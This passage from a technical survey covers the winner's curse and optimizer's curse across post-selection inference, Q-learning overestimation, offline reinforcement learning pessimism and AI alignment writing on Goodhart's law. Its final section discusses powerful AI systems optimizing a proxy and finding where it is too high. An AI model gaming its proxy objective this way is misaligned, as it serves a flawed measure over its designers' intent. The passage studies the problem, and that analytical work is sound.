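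The noise was also well understood. With thousands of participants, the error in each estimate is close to normal, and standard software calculates the standard error, which all four corrections depend on. If the calculated standard errors were too small, the estimates would spread more widely than the assumed noise could explain, and a method fitted to this spread would treat the extra noise as real differences between variants.

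Researchers could also check corrected estimates in a replication sample of people whose data had not been used to select the associations. Palmer and Pe'er note that many studies report an average of the original and replication estimates, which brings back part of the bias. *Unbiased estimation of odds ratios* gives a method for combining the two that corrects for the selection and is more precise than using the replication sample alone.

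Replication exposes noise, but it does not expose errors that both samples share. The two halves of the UK Biobank data share recruitment and laboratory methods, so a distortion from either would appear in both halves and look like a real effect. A less similar sample may reveal such errors, but the true value may also differ there. Palmer and Pe'er found 13 papers with replication in another continental ancestry, and in these the locations with the best statistical chance of replicating did so less often than predicted. A reported variant is often just located near the one that affects the trait, and the correlation between the two can differ between populations.

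## Confidence intervals for the option that came out best, 2013 to 2026

Geneticists could learn a prior from a million estimates, and they often had a second sample to check their results. A government that tests a job-training program at 13 sites has too few results to learn much about the prior, and a second trial takes years. Since about 2013, statisticians and economists have developed methods for such cases, called post-selection inference. These methods correct the estimate and confidence interval for a selected option, with a guarantee that holds whatever the true values are. They don't require a prior, but the analyst has to know how noisy the estimates are.

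An ordinary 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of an estimate. Suppose n options are equally good and their estimates have independent normal noise. The highest estimate lies less than 1.96 standard errors above the true value only if all n estimates do, and each does with probability 0.975. The winner's interval therefore contains its true value with probability of about 0.975^n. This probability, called the interval's coverage, is still 95% for two options but falls to 78% for ten and 28% for fifty.

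### Guarantees for one winner or for the average winner

A conditional guarantee applies to each possible winner separately. Among the repetitions in which option A comes out best, 95% of the intervals must contain A's true value. An unconditional guarantee requires only that 95% of the intervals across all repetitions contain the winner's true value.

An interval's coverage over all trials can differ greatly from its coverage over the trials that an unlikely winner wins. Suppose the noise in each option's estimate has a standard deviation of 1 and option A is truly 4 units worse than option B. A wins about once in 430 trials, and when it does, its estimate is too high by 2.2 on average. An interval extending 2.24 on either side of the winner's estimate contains the winner's true value in at least 95% of all trials, but in only about half of the trials that A wins.

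*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) developed intervals with unconditional guarantees and intervals with conditional ones. A housing authority that applies one selection rule in many cities cares about the average result, so an unconditional guarantee is enough. If researchers publish a result only when certain treatments win, readers need a conditional guarantee, because they never see the other cases. Andrews and colleagues recommend the unconditional guarantee unless there is a specific reason to require the conditional one, which is stronger but usually makes the intervals less precise.

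### Splitting the data and widening the interval

The simplest way to get a conditional guarantee is sample splitting, in which the analyst chooses an option with one half of the data and estimates its value from the other. In simulations based on a 13-site job-training trial, Andrews and colleagues found that choosing with half the data lowered the true effect of the selected site by $514 on average, more than a quarter of what a choice from the full data achieved. The interval is also about 41% wider, since halving the data multiplies the standard error by √2. Some of this loss is avoidable because, as Fithian, Sun and Taylor showed in 2017, the first half still contains usable information about the selected option after the choice.

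Berk and colleagues (2013) studied regression analysts who decide which variables to include after looking at the results. Their method uses all the data for both selection and the confidence intervals. Its simultaneous intervals are wide enough that all of them contain their true values at once in 95% of repetitions. The winner's interval therefore contains its true value at least that often, however the analyst picked the winner. With independent estimates, the interval must extend 2.24 standard errors to either side for two options, 2.8 for ten and 3.28 for fifty.

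This approach works even when the selection rule is unknown, but the interval stays just as wide when one option is so far ahead that selection hardly matters. Zrnic and Fithian later proposed a version whose interval is shorter when there is a clear winner.

### The two-option case

Lee and colleagues (2016) developed conditional intervals for the lasso, a regression method that selects variables by setting the coefficients of the others to zero. They showed how to calculate the exact distribution of a normal estimate given the selection, provided the selection can be written as a set of linear inequalities. Picking the highest estimate meets this condition, because the winner's estimate must be at least as high as each of the others.

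For two options with independent noise of standard deviation 1, the calculation is short. Call the winner's estimate x, its unknown true value μ, and the runner-up's estimate y. If y is fixed, the first option wins only when its estimate exceeds y. Among those cases, the probability that its estimate also exceeds x is

[1 − Φ(x − μ)] / [1 − Φ(y − μ)],

where Φ is again the chance of a standard normal draw below a given value. The corrected estimate is the μ that makes this probability one half. It is too high exactly when the winner's score lands in the upper half of its possible scores, and too low when the score lands in the lower half. Such an estimate is median-unbiased, meaning that it is equally likely to be too high or too low. Replacing one half with 2.5% and 97.5% gives the two ends of a 95% interval.

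Suppose the winner scored 1.0 and the runner-up 0.8. If the winner's true value μ were 1.0, it would score above 1.0 in 86% of the cases in which it beat 0.8. That figure drops to 50% only when μ is about −2.3. An option with that true value has roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring above 0.8 and a 1 in 2,000 chance of scoring above 1.0. If the winner scored 4.0 instead, the estimate would stay near 4.0, because an option worth 4 almost always beats 0.8 and the condition therefore excludes very few cases.

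The table includes the hybrid estimate that Andrews and colleagues proposed as a remedy for these extreme results.

| Winner's score | Runner-up's score | Conditional estimate | Hybrid estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | −2.3 | −1.6 |
| 1.0 | 0.95 | −12.8 | −2.0 |
| 4.0 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Raising the runner-up's score from 0.8 to 0.95, a small change compared with the noise, lowers the conditional estimate by more than 10. A score just above the cutoff suggests that the true value is low but gives little information about how low. The genetic correction based on conditional likelihood had the same weakness just above the significance threshold. For scores of 1.0 and 0.8, the conditional 95% interval runs from −17.5 to 2.5, while the ordinary interval runs from −1.0 to 3.0. The average length of the conditional interval over repeated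 trials is infinite, so Andrews and colleagues compare median lengths.

The hybrid method starts with a 99.5% simultaneous interval, which for two options extends 3.02 to either side of the winner's score. It then repeats the conditional calculation, assuming that the true value lies inside that interval. With a winning score of 1.0, the estimate therefore cannot fall below about −2.0. For scores of 1.0 and 0.8, the final 95% interval runs from −2.0 to 2.5.

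In exchange, the guarantee holds only on average over winners. The half-percent chance that the first interval is wrong counts toward the total error of 5%, so the final interval is slightly wider. When there is a clear winner, the final interval extends at most 2.0025 standard errors to either side, compared with 1.96 for the ordinary interval. The hybrid limits the damage from a near tie, but an estimate of −1.6 for an option that scored 1.0 is still a drastic correction.

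### Job training in San Jose

The 13-site trial was JOBSTART, which offered education, training and job placement to high-school dropouts in the United States in the 1980s. At the Center for Employment Training in San Jose, participants earned over $6,500 more than the control group during the third and fourth years. The other 12 sites had small, statistically insignificant effects. In the 1990s, the Department of Labor tried to reproduce the San Jose program at 12 new sites. Participants there earned $1,135 less than the control group during the third and fourth years, with a standard error of $1,315.

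This looks like a typical winner's curse, and Andrews and colleagues used simulations to test whether it was. Because noise makes estimates vary more than the true effects do, they assumed true effects that varied about half as much as the estimates. The winning site's estimate was too high in more than 80% of repetitions, typically by nearly $2,000. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true effect about 80% of the time.

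For the actual data, however, the conditional and hybrid estimates were within $3 of the original, because San Jose was so far ahead of the other sites. The conditional and hybrid intervals were within about 4% of the ordinary interval's length, while the simultaneous interval was 47% longer. Andrews and colleagues also calculated the range in which a new trial's result should fall if the effect had stayed the same. That range contained only positive values, so selection alone could not explain the failure in the 1990s. The San Jose center had also succeeded in a separate trial with single mothers, and its close ties to local employers may have been hard to copy.

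The original standard errors no longer exist, so Andrews and colleagues inferred them from other published figures. The conclusion would change only if the standard errors were at least 1.72 times as large as those estimates, but the San Jose result would then have missed the significance level that the original researchers reported.

If the standard deviation of the true effects is half that of the estimates, shrinkage with a normal prior and equal noise at every site would have kept only about a quarter of San Jose's lead over the average. As with Roberto Clemente, this is a good rule for the group but may be wrong for an exceptional member. A normal prior treats such exceptions as rare, while the conditional method makes no assumption about how common they are. Thirteen sites provide little evidence about which approach is right.

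### Fundraising letters

The 2021 working paper version of *Inference on Winners* instead uses a fundraising experiment in which the top results were almost tied. Dean Karlan and John List sent letters to 50,083 previous donors to a political charity. A control group received a standard letter, and the others received one of 36 versions that offered to match their donations on different terms. The best version raised $1.52 per letter and the second best $1.51.

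| Method | Estimate for the best letter | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | $1.52 | $0.83 to $2.20 |
| Simultaneous | – | $0.40 to $2.63 |
| Conditional | −$7.49 | −$47.66 to $1.42 |
| Hybrid | $0.20 | $0.19 to $1.47 |

Donors cannot give a negative amount, so the conditional estimate becomes zero in practice. The hybrid estimate is also hard to believe. The control letter raised $0.81 and the matching letters averaged $0.92, so shrinking the best result toward that average would give a value between $0.92 and $1.52. But the hybrid estimate is close to the lowest value the method allows, about 3.8 standard errors below the original estimate. The hybrid upper limit of $1.47 is more informative because it suggests that the original estimate is too high.

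Andrews and colleagues also simulated the experiment, treating the original results as the true values. The raw estimate of the winner was too high in almost every repetition, with a median error of $0.61. The hybrid's median error was −$0.18. Regardless of direction, however, the hybrid was typically off by $0.64 and the raw estimate by $0.61. The correction balanced overestimates and underestimates more evenly but did not make the errors smaller.

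### Neighborhoods and the normal prior

The neighborhood application has enough data to compare these methods with empirical Bayes. The Opportunity Atlas estimates how well children from low-income families in each U.S. census tract do as adults. Housing authorities in Seattle and King County used it to choose neighborhoods for a program that helped families with housing vouchers move. Andrews and colleagues similarly selected the top third of tracts in each of the 50 largest commuting zones. They measured how much higher children from the selected tracts rank in the national income distribution than children from the tracts where voucher families lived.

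| Method | Average gain in income rank (percentile points) | Average width of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.25 | 1.13 |
| Hybrid | 10.27 | 3.58 |
| Conditional | 8.19 | 21.46 |

The selected tracts still look much better after correction, but the ordinary intervals are far too narrow. As in Gelman's decision trees, averaging removes most of the random variation but not the bias. If an interval extends only about 0.6 points to either side, a bias of one point is enough to make it miss the true value.

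The atlas team had shrunk its estimates by empirical Bayes, using a normal prior whose mean depends on each tract's characteristics. In the simulations, Andrews and colleagues found that this reduced the bias but did not eliminate it, leaving an upward bias in some zones and a downward bias in others. Interval coverage ranged from less than 1% to over 90% across zones. Even when the researchers selected tracts by their shrunken estimates, coverage averaged only about 59%.

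Dawid's argument that selection leaves a posterior mean unchanged assumes a correct prior, so it does not conflict with this finding. In many zones, true mobility did not appear to be normally distributed, and an error in the prior's shape matters most in the upper tail, where the selected tracts are. In the published paper's simulations, Andrews and colleagues found that interval coverage tended to be lower in the zones where the normal distribution fitted worse. James and Stein's result that shrinkage lowers total squared error does not depend on a normal prior, but it does not guarantee unbiased estimates or accurate intervals for the selected tracts.

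Empirical Bayes nevertheless had the smallest typical error of any method in most zones. Someone who needs the best single forecast may reasonably prefer empirical Bayes to a median-unbiased estimate, but its intervals are a poor guide to how wrong that forecast might be.

### Several winners at once

The options ranked second and third can be overestimated too. *Inference for Losers* (Andrews, Bowen and colleagues, 2022) extends the methods to league tables, where readers may care about every rank.

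Guarantees for several selected options at once are harder, because the conditional calculation then involves many variables. *Inference on Multiple Winners with Applications to Microcredit and Economic Mobility* (Petrou-Zeniou and Shaikh, 2024) proposes a two-step method. The first step uses the gaps between estimates to find the options that could plausibly have won, and the second calculates simultaneous intervals for those options alone. The intervals are narrower because they don't have to allow for options with almost no chance of winning.

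When Petrou-Zeniou and Shaikh applied this to individual tracts in Seattle, they could not rule out zero benefit for most of the selected tracts. They conclude that most of these selections reflect noise. Andrews and colleagues' positive result was for the average of the selected group, which can be estimated much more precisely than the benefit of any single tract. A tract can be better than average even if its own estimate is too noisy to show it.

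Their other application covers six studies of microcredit, or small loans to poor households. Four had found statistically significant effects on household consumption. After correction, the intervals for Bosnia and Morocco still excluded zero, but those for Mexico and Mongolia did not. This result depends on how the method divides the allowance for error among the studies. It gives all four intervals almost the same width, determined mostly by the noisiest studies, so Mongolia's interval includes zero even though its estimate is more than four standard errors from zero. If each interval instead extended 2.63 of its own standard errors to either side (the multiplier for simultaneous coverage of six independent estimates), only Mongolia's effect would remain significant among the four.

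Companies that run online experiments often want the total effect of all the features they launched. Lee and Shen studied the bias in such totals in 2018. Suppose a company launches a feature if its estimated effect exceeds a threshold c. With normal noise of standard deviation σ, a feature with true effect μ adds an average excess of

σ × φ((c − μ)/σ)

to the total, where φ is the standard normal density and the average includes the times when the feature fails the test and adds nothing. If 100 features each have a true effect of 1, the noise is 1 and the threshold is 1.96, about 17 pass. Their true effects add up to 17, but their estimates add up to 42. The company doesn't know the true effects, but it can put the estimates from all 100 experiments into the formula. That gives an average correction of about 22, close to the actual excess of 25.

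### Evaluating a choice and improving it

Most of these methods take the selection rule as given and estimate the value of the option it has already selected. If a decision maker switches to the runner-up because it scored 0.8 and the winner's corrected estimate is −2.3, they are comparing an uncorrected score with a corrected one and using a new selection rule. Andrews and colleagues warn that the guarantees would then no longer apply without a further correction. Posterior means can be used both to choose an option and to estimate its value, but only with a suitable prior.

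Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, change how the policy is chosen. They consider organizations that use a predictive model to decide who receives which treatment, and then need a statistically significant result to show that the new policy beats the old one. They choose a policy using both its predicted improvement and its chance of passing that test.

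The test uses separate data collected under the old policy. Each person's outcome Y gets a weight W, the probability of the treatment they received under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The estimated improvement is the average of

Y × (W − 1).

If the new policy leaves someone's treatment probabilities unchanged, W is 1 and that person adds neither improvement nor noise.

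Suppose the old policy assigned treatment by a coin flip in two groups of 100 people. Treatment raises the average outcome from −0.25 to 0.25 in both groups, but the standard deviation of outcomes is 1 in the first group and 5 in the second.

| New policy | Average improvement per person | Expected improvement in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the first group, keep the coin flip for the second | 0.125 | 2.5 |
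| Treat everyone | 0.25 | 1.0 |

Treating everyone doubles the expected benefit but, unlike the first policy, would probably fail a test that requires 1.96 standard errors. Bastani and colleagues calculate the range of best compromises between expected benefit and the chance of passing the test, and let the decision maker pick one. The policy most likely to pass stays close to the old one, and the compromises often assign treatments at random. Adding people with very noisy outcomes to the data can even make the policy with the highest expected benefit harder to confirm.

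An organization that trusts its predictions and wants only the best outcomes should still treat everyone. The compromise is useful when a policy must pass a test before anyone will adopt it. The theoretical analysis assumes that the average outcome and variance for each person under each treatment are known. In practice, a predictive model estimates them, and its errors can have causes other than sampling noise. The separate test data can reveal that the model wrongly predicted a benefit for some group, but only after the method has chosen the policy.

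## Overestimation and pessimism in reinforcement learning, 1993 to 2021

The corrections so far treat each choice as a single event. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent makes a long series of choices and uses its estimate for the best-looking option at one step to calculate its estimates for earlier steps. An overestimate can therefore spread through the series. Researchers described this problem in 1993 and corrected part of it in 2010. Around 2020, they developed pessimistic rules for agents that learn from a fixed set of records, and from 2023 they developed similar rules for language models.

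### How the error spreads

At each step an agent observes a state, such as its position in a maze, takes an action, and receives a reward and a new state. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy. The value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and acts as well as possible afterward. In this total, a reward that arrives k steps later counts γ^k times as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1.

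Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates these values from experience. After each step, it moves its estimate for the action just taken toward

reward + γ × (highest estimate among the actions available in the new state).

Each estimate thus depends on other estimates. Reinforcement learning researchers call this bootstrapping, which is unrelated to the statistical bootstrap that geneticists use.

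Taking the highest estimate introduces the winner's curse at every step. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated its size when n actions are equally good and each estimate has an independent error that is equally likely to lie anywhere between −ε and ε. The highest estimate is then too high on average by

ε(n − 1)/(n + 1).

Kagel and Levin's bidders need the same correction. Overestimation shrinks when one action is clearly best, so Thrun and Schwartz expected it to cause more trouble in navigation, where many moves are about equally good, than in board games, where few are.

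Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, with γ = 0.95, five actions in every state, and errors of up to 0.15. If the actions are equally good, the excess is 0.1 at each step. The final move is worth 1. The move before it is worth 0.95, but its estimate averages 0.95 × (1 + 0.1), or about 1.05. The estimate for the move before that is based on this inflated figure and adds a further excess.

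| Moves before the final one | True value | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 1.36 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 1.83 |

No policy can earn more than 1 here, yet the estimates approach 1.9. They also rank positions far from the goal above positions next to it, so the forecast error at each step leads to wrong choices. If the excess c is the same at every step, this reversal occurs whenever γ exceeds 1/(1 + c), which is 0.91 in the example.

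A lower γ prevents the reversal but makes distant rewards count for so little that small errors can hide them. Thrun and Schwartz calculated that on a path of 60 moves with five actions, ε must be below about 0.0094 for any γ to work, even if the agent has already learned every later value correctly. In their experiments with a simulated robot, learning failed completely at γ = 0.98. With one type of neural network, the estimates were often too high by 10 or more, although the largest possible reward was 1.

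### Double estimators

Hado van Hasselt connected Q-learning's overestimation to the optimizer's curse and to Capen's oil leases. His algorithm in *Double Q-learning* (2010) uses sample splitting at every step, keeping two sets of estimates, A and B, learned from separate experiences. To update A, it finds the next action with the highest value in A but uses B's estimate of that action's value. To update B, it reverses the roles.

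B's estimate is unbiased for the action that A selected, but Q-learning requires the value of the best action, and A sometimes selects a worse one. With three actions worth −1, 0 and 1 and a noise of 1, the highest estimate averages 1.22, and an independent second estimate of the same action averages 0.68. The best action is worth 1, so the double estimator is too low by 0.32, a larger error than the single estimator's overestimate of 0.22. When all three actions are equally good, the double estimator has no bias.

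Van Hasselt tested Double Q-learning on roulette, with 170 possible bets and the option to stop playing. Almost every bet loses about 5 cents per dollar on average. After 100,000 rounds of updates to every action, ordinary Q-learning valued each bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. A better schedule for the size of the updates reduced this to about $9.60, but the agent would still keep betting. Double Q-learning approached the correct values much faster. In a small maze with random rewards, its estimate of the starting position's value was hardly better than that of Q-learning, but its policy earned much more.

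*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) showed that overestimation does not require random errors. Suppose m actions are equally good, and the errors in their estimated values average zero across the actions and have a mean square of C. The highest estimate must then be too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). This bound holds whether the errors come from chance or from a model too simple to fit the true values, and the errors don't have to be independent.

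DQN, a neural network that learned to play 49 Atari video games from the screen image, overestimated its future scores in all 49, even though the games are deterministic. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, its actual scores fell as its estimates rose. In Pong, it played optimally despite a slight overestimate.

Their correction, Double DQN, selects an action with the current network and evaluates it with an older copy. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%, the median score across the games rose from 93.5% to 114.7%. But the older copy shares many of the current network's errors, so it is a poor substitute for an independent estimate. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the correction as partial.

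Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, found Double DQN ineffective in systems where one network chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates their values. They trained two critics and used the smaller of the two estimates. This limits overestimation but can cause underestimation. If two estimates of an action's value have independent normal errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the smaller one is 0.56 too low on average.

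The net bias also depends on the number of actions. Suppose that an agent takes the smaller of two estimates for each action and then picks the action with the highest result. If there are two equally good actions, the chosen action's estimate is 0.10 too low. With ten, it is 0.67 too high, compared with 1.54 when the agent uses one estimate per action. *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) describes a later method that reduces the underestimation by using a weighted combination of the smaller estimate and the average of the two.

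### Learning from a fixed set of records

An agent that can act in its environment tends to try the actions it overrates, so it can learn from the results and correct its mistakes. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent has only a fixed set of records, such as a hospital's past treatments and their results. If an action looks good in the records only by luck, they may contain no evidence that it isn't.

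Suppose an action earns a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Action A succeeded in 700 of 1,000 past attempts, and action B succeeded in its only attempt. The raw averages are 0.70 and 1.00, so an agent that relies on them will always choose B.

A lower confidence bound subtracts a margin of λ/√n from the average reward over n trials. By Hoeffding's inequality, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average exceeds its true value by more than this margin with probability at most exp(−2λ²). For λ = 1.36 this is 2.5%, so two such bounds both hold with probability at least 95%.

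| Action | Trials | Average | Margin | Lower confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.66 |
| B | 1 | 1.00 | 1.36 | −0.36 |

The bound for B is negative, which no reward can be, so it is useless as an estimate, but it correctly shows that one success guarantees almost nothing. A pessimistic agent chooses A. Thrun and Schwartz had already suggested in 1993 that learning systems should predict low values where data are sparse.

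### Covering the best policy instead of every policy

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, explained why this rule needs less data than choosing by raw averages. They argued that overestimates do more harm than underestimates. A single bad option can be chosen if its value is greatly overestimated, whereas underestimating a bad option does no harm, and underestimating a good one matters little if another good option remains.

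A short proof shows the consequence. Let w be the margin of error for each option, and suppose that every true value μ lies within w of its estimate V. Call the selected option s and the truly best option b, as before. If s has the highest raw estimate, then

μ(s) ≥ V(s) − w(s) ≥ V(b) − w(s) ≥ μ(b) − w(b) − w(s).

The loss is at most w(b) + w(s). Since s could be any option, this guarantee is good only if the data cover all of them well. If s instead has the highest lower bound, V − w, then

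μ(s) ≥ V(s) − w(s) ≥ V(b) − w(b) ≥ μ(b) − 2w(b).

Now the loss is at most twice the margin of the best option, however uncertain the others are. If A is the better action in the two-action example, the pessimistic agent loses at most 0.09. If B is better, the bound is 2.7, which is too large to be useful, because the data hardly cover B.

Buckman and colleagues give an extreme example with 1,000 actions. The data contain 10,000 trials of the first action, which succeeds 99% of the time, and one trial of each of the other 999, which succeed 1% of the time. At least one bad action almost certainly succeeded in its only trial, while the good action almost certainly failed at least once. Choosing the action with the highest raw average therefore gives nearly the worst possible result, while choosing the one with the highest lower bound almost always gives the best.

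Few real problems offer 1,000 actions at once, but in a problem with many states, the choice is among whole policies. With 20 states and four actions in each, there are about a trillion ways to assign an action to every state. Buckman and colleagues argue that most of these policies are bad and that the data contain little information about most of them, so the value of some bad policy will probably be greatly overestimated. Subtracting the same amount from every estimate would not help, because it leaves their order unchanged.

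Jin, Yang and Wang extended the guarantee to sequences of actions in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020), published at a conference in 2021. The margin at each step now has to cover errors in predicting both the reward and the value of the next state. With high probability, the pessimistic policy's loss is at most

2 × (expected sum of the margins along the best policy's path).

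If the best policy takes ten steps and the margin at each is 0.01, the loss is at most 0.2, even if the data contain nothing about other paths. If the best policy requires an action that nobody ever tried, the bound is large. For problems in which rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features, Jin and colleagues proved that no method can improve on this bound by more than factors that depend on the number of features and steps. The bound holds whatever policies the data cover, but it is small only if they cover the best one. The theorem also requires the margins to be correct, which is much harder to ensure for a neural network than for a table of counts.

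### Conservative Q-learning

Aviral Kumar and colleagues avoided calculating margins. Their method, from *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), changes how the estimates are trained so that they give a lower bound on the true value. A common form, which *Beyond Shallow Behavior* (2025) writes out, adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

α × (average estimate over a broad range of actions − average estimate over actions in the data).

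Training minimizes the loss, which lowers the estimates of actions that are rare in the data, relative to the estimates of common actions. The constant α controls the strength of the effect.

For actions A and B, suppose that the usual loss is half the average squared error over the records and the broad range gives both actions equal weight. With d for an action's share of the records, the trained estimate is

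average reward − α × (1/(2d) − 1).

With α = 0.001, A's estimate stays at 0.70 and B's falls from 1.00 to 0.50, so A ranks higher. But the correction depends only on each action's share of the data. If the records contained 10,000 trials of A and ten of B, all ten successful, B's estimate would still be 0.50, even though the margin in its lower confidence bound would fall from 1.36 to 0.43.

Buckman and colleagues place conservative Q-learning in a family of methods that penalize a policy for departing from the behavior in the data. The KL penalty in RLHF is similar. Buckman and colleagues show that such a penalty is equivalent to an uncertainty penalty with a very crude measure of uncertainty. This kind of penalty can keep a policy from reaching the optimum even with unlimited data.

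In Buckman and colleagues' experiments on a small grid, penalties based on actual uncertainty worked best. They had no sound way to calculate that uncertainty for neural networks, so there they could test only the cruder kind of penalty. It did well in most of the four simple video games they tried, but in Freeway it barely improved on copying the recorded behavior, while an agent without pessimism was nearly optimal on some of the data sets. Two other offline methods from 2020 measured uncertainty by the disagreement within an ensemble, which Buckman and colleagues considered poorly justified in theory. Later work has also tried to reduce excessive pessimism. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) tries to do this by learning from several recorded steps at a time.

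### Pessimism and shrinkage

Shrinkage also gives less weight to noisy estimates, and choosing the option with the highest posterior mean gives the best average result if the prior is right. Choosing the option with the highest lower confidence bound instead gives the best guarantee, because the bound is a value that the option will probably exceed.

The two can disagree. Suppose A succeeded only 600 times in 1,000 trials, while B still has one success in one trial. Under one possible prior, every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Under another, most actions are bad and the average success rate is 0.1 (a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 9).

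| Rule | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw average | 0.60 | 1.00 | B |
| Lower confidence bound | 0.56 | −0.36 | A |
| Posterior mean, all rates equally likely | 0.60 | 0.67 | B |
| Posterior mean, most actions bad | 0.60 | 0.18 | A |

If all success rates really are equally likely, an agent that faces many such choices will do better on average with B, but it will sometimes choose an action that almost never works. A hospital may refuse that risk even if its average results are worse, while a company testing web page designs should probably accept it.

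Buckman and colleagues' claim that good policies are rare is a prior. Someone who could state that prior precisely could use shrinkage and would also choose A. Pessimism is attractive when nobody can state the prior precisely, because its guarantee holds whatever the true values are. But the lower bound is a poor forecast. A's true rate is probably close to 0.60, so a planner who expects 0.56 will usually underestimate it.

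### When optimism does just as well

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, questioned whether worst-case loss really favors pessimism. They studied the simplest offline problem, a single choice among k actions with a fixed number of past trials of each. Their rules choose the action with the highest value of

average reward + a/√(number of trials).

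The rule is pessimistic when a is negative, chooses by raw averages when a is zero, and is optimistic when a is positive. Xiao and colleagues proved that, if a is not too large in either direction, all these rules are minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor, meaning that no other rule has a much smaller worst-case loss.

The reason is that an agent following any rule has to guess about actions with few trials. If A's true success rate is 0.6 and B's is 0.9, the pessimistic agent chooses A and loses 0.3. If B's is 0.1, the optimistic agent chooses B and loses 0.5. The worst case covers every possible set of true values, so it includes an unfavorable one for each rule. When all the actions have the same number of trials, each gets the same adjustment, so the rules make identical choices.

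The rules do differ on individual problems. Pessimism works well if the data cover at least one good action. Optimism requires that the data cover all the actions worse than some good one, so that none of the worse actions is overestimated. Xiao and colleagues compared the guarantees for the two rules when a random subset of the actions has unlimited trials and the rest have one each. With ten actions, five of which have unlimited trials, the guarantee for pessimism is better with probability at least 99.6%. In simulations with two actions, each rule was best in half of the problems, but as the number of actions grew, pessimism became best in nearly all of them. Optimism did best when the good actions had few trials and all the others had many.

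They also proved that no rule can come close to the best achievable result on every problem. To distinguish the rules, they therefore divided the loss on each problem by the difficulty of estimating the best action's value. By this standard, pessimism is nearly optimal, while optimism and raw averages can be arbitrarily worse. The standard favors pessimism because it requires a small loss only when the best action's value is easy to estimate. It is therefore much better suited to records of competent people at work, which usually contain many good actions, than to a search for something better than anyone has yet tried.

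## Regressional Goodhart as a new name for regression to the mean, 2011 to 2024

Writers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their designers intend, took the optimizer's curse from decision analysis rather than from reinforcement learning. In September 2011, Luke Muehlhauser explained Smith and Winkler's paper in a post on the forum LessWrong, *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The post cites the older literature and takes an example with three equally good options from the 2009 edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook. It does not mention Goodhart's law, under which alignment writers later classified the effect.

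The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a pattern in data tends to break down when people try to use it for control. The better-known version, by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, if regulators require banks to hold reserves of 3%, accountants will arrange the balance sheets to show the highest reserves the rules allow, and reported reserves become a poorer guide to whether a bank is sound.

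Eliezer Yudkowsky combined Goodhart's law with the optimizer's curse in *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry circulating by 2017. He argued that a powerful AI system optimizing a proxy for human values will tend to find the places where the proxy is too high, even if the proxy is unbiased on average.

Yudkowsky credited auction theory with the winner's curse, and decision analysis with the optimizer's curse and its Bayesian remedy. He objected that the remedy requires a correct prior and correct variances, because a search over enough options will also find any flaws in those.

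### Four kinds of failure

In *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse* (2017), Scott Garrabrant divided Yudkowsky's curse into three levels. He called the mildest "regressing to the mean." To illustrate the next level, he imagined a proxy that can be any whole number from 0 to 1,000. The true value equals the proxy, except that it is 0 when the proxy is 1,000. The correlation between the two is above 0.99, but the option with the highest proxy is among the worst.

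Garrabrant soon replaced this list with one of four types and renamed the mildest "regressional Goodhart." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define the four as follows:

- Regressional: selecting for a high proxy also selects for error in the proxy.
- Extremal: selection reaches a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds, as when the wind is too strong for an instrument to measure correctly.
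- Causal: the decision maker's own action changes the relationship, as when someone builds so many windmills that they slow the wind.
- Adversarial: someone with different goals exploits the proxy, as in the story, possibly a legend, of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

In the taxonomy, noise is only one reason a proxy can fail. Shrinkage addresses the regressional type, but not an instrument that breaks in extreme conditions or people who breed cobras to collect a bounty on them. Statisticians knew about these other problems, but their corrections for selection mostly did not address them.

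The new name also separated the effect from its known correction. For the regressional type, Manheim and Garrabrant credit only the phrase "tails come apart," from another forum post, and they describe the effect as unavoidable. An imperfect proxy will differ from the goal, but a posterior mean based on the right prior does not overestimate the goal on average. Decision analysts already had this correction, but the paper does not mention it.

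The name "Goodhart" also suggests a collapse, which normally distributed noise does not cause. Yudkowsky acknowledged that if proxy and true value are jointly normal and positively correlated, choosing the highest proxy is still the best way to get a high true value. He added that nobody had yet convincingly written out the exact conditions for Goodhart's curse. Later work partly filled this gap by studying how often very large errors occur.

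### What happens at very high scores

The model in this work is

U = V + X,

where U is the proxy, V is the true value and X is the error. (In earlier formulas, V stood for the estimate.) In the simplest version, X is independent of V, so good and bad options have the same distribution of errors. If V and X are normal with mean zero and variances τ² and σ², the shrinkage formula gives the average true value of options with proxy U:

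[τ²/(τ² + σ²)] × U.

This average keeps rising with U, however high U gets. With other kinds of noise, it may not.

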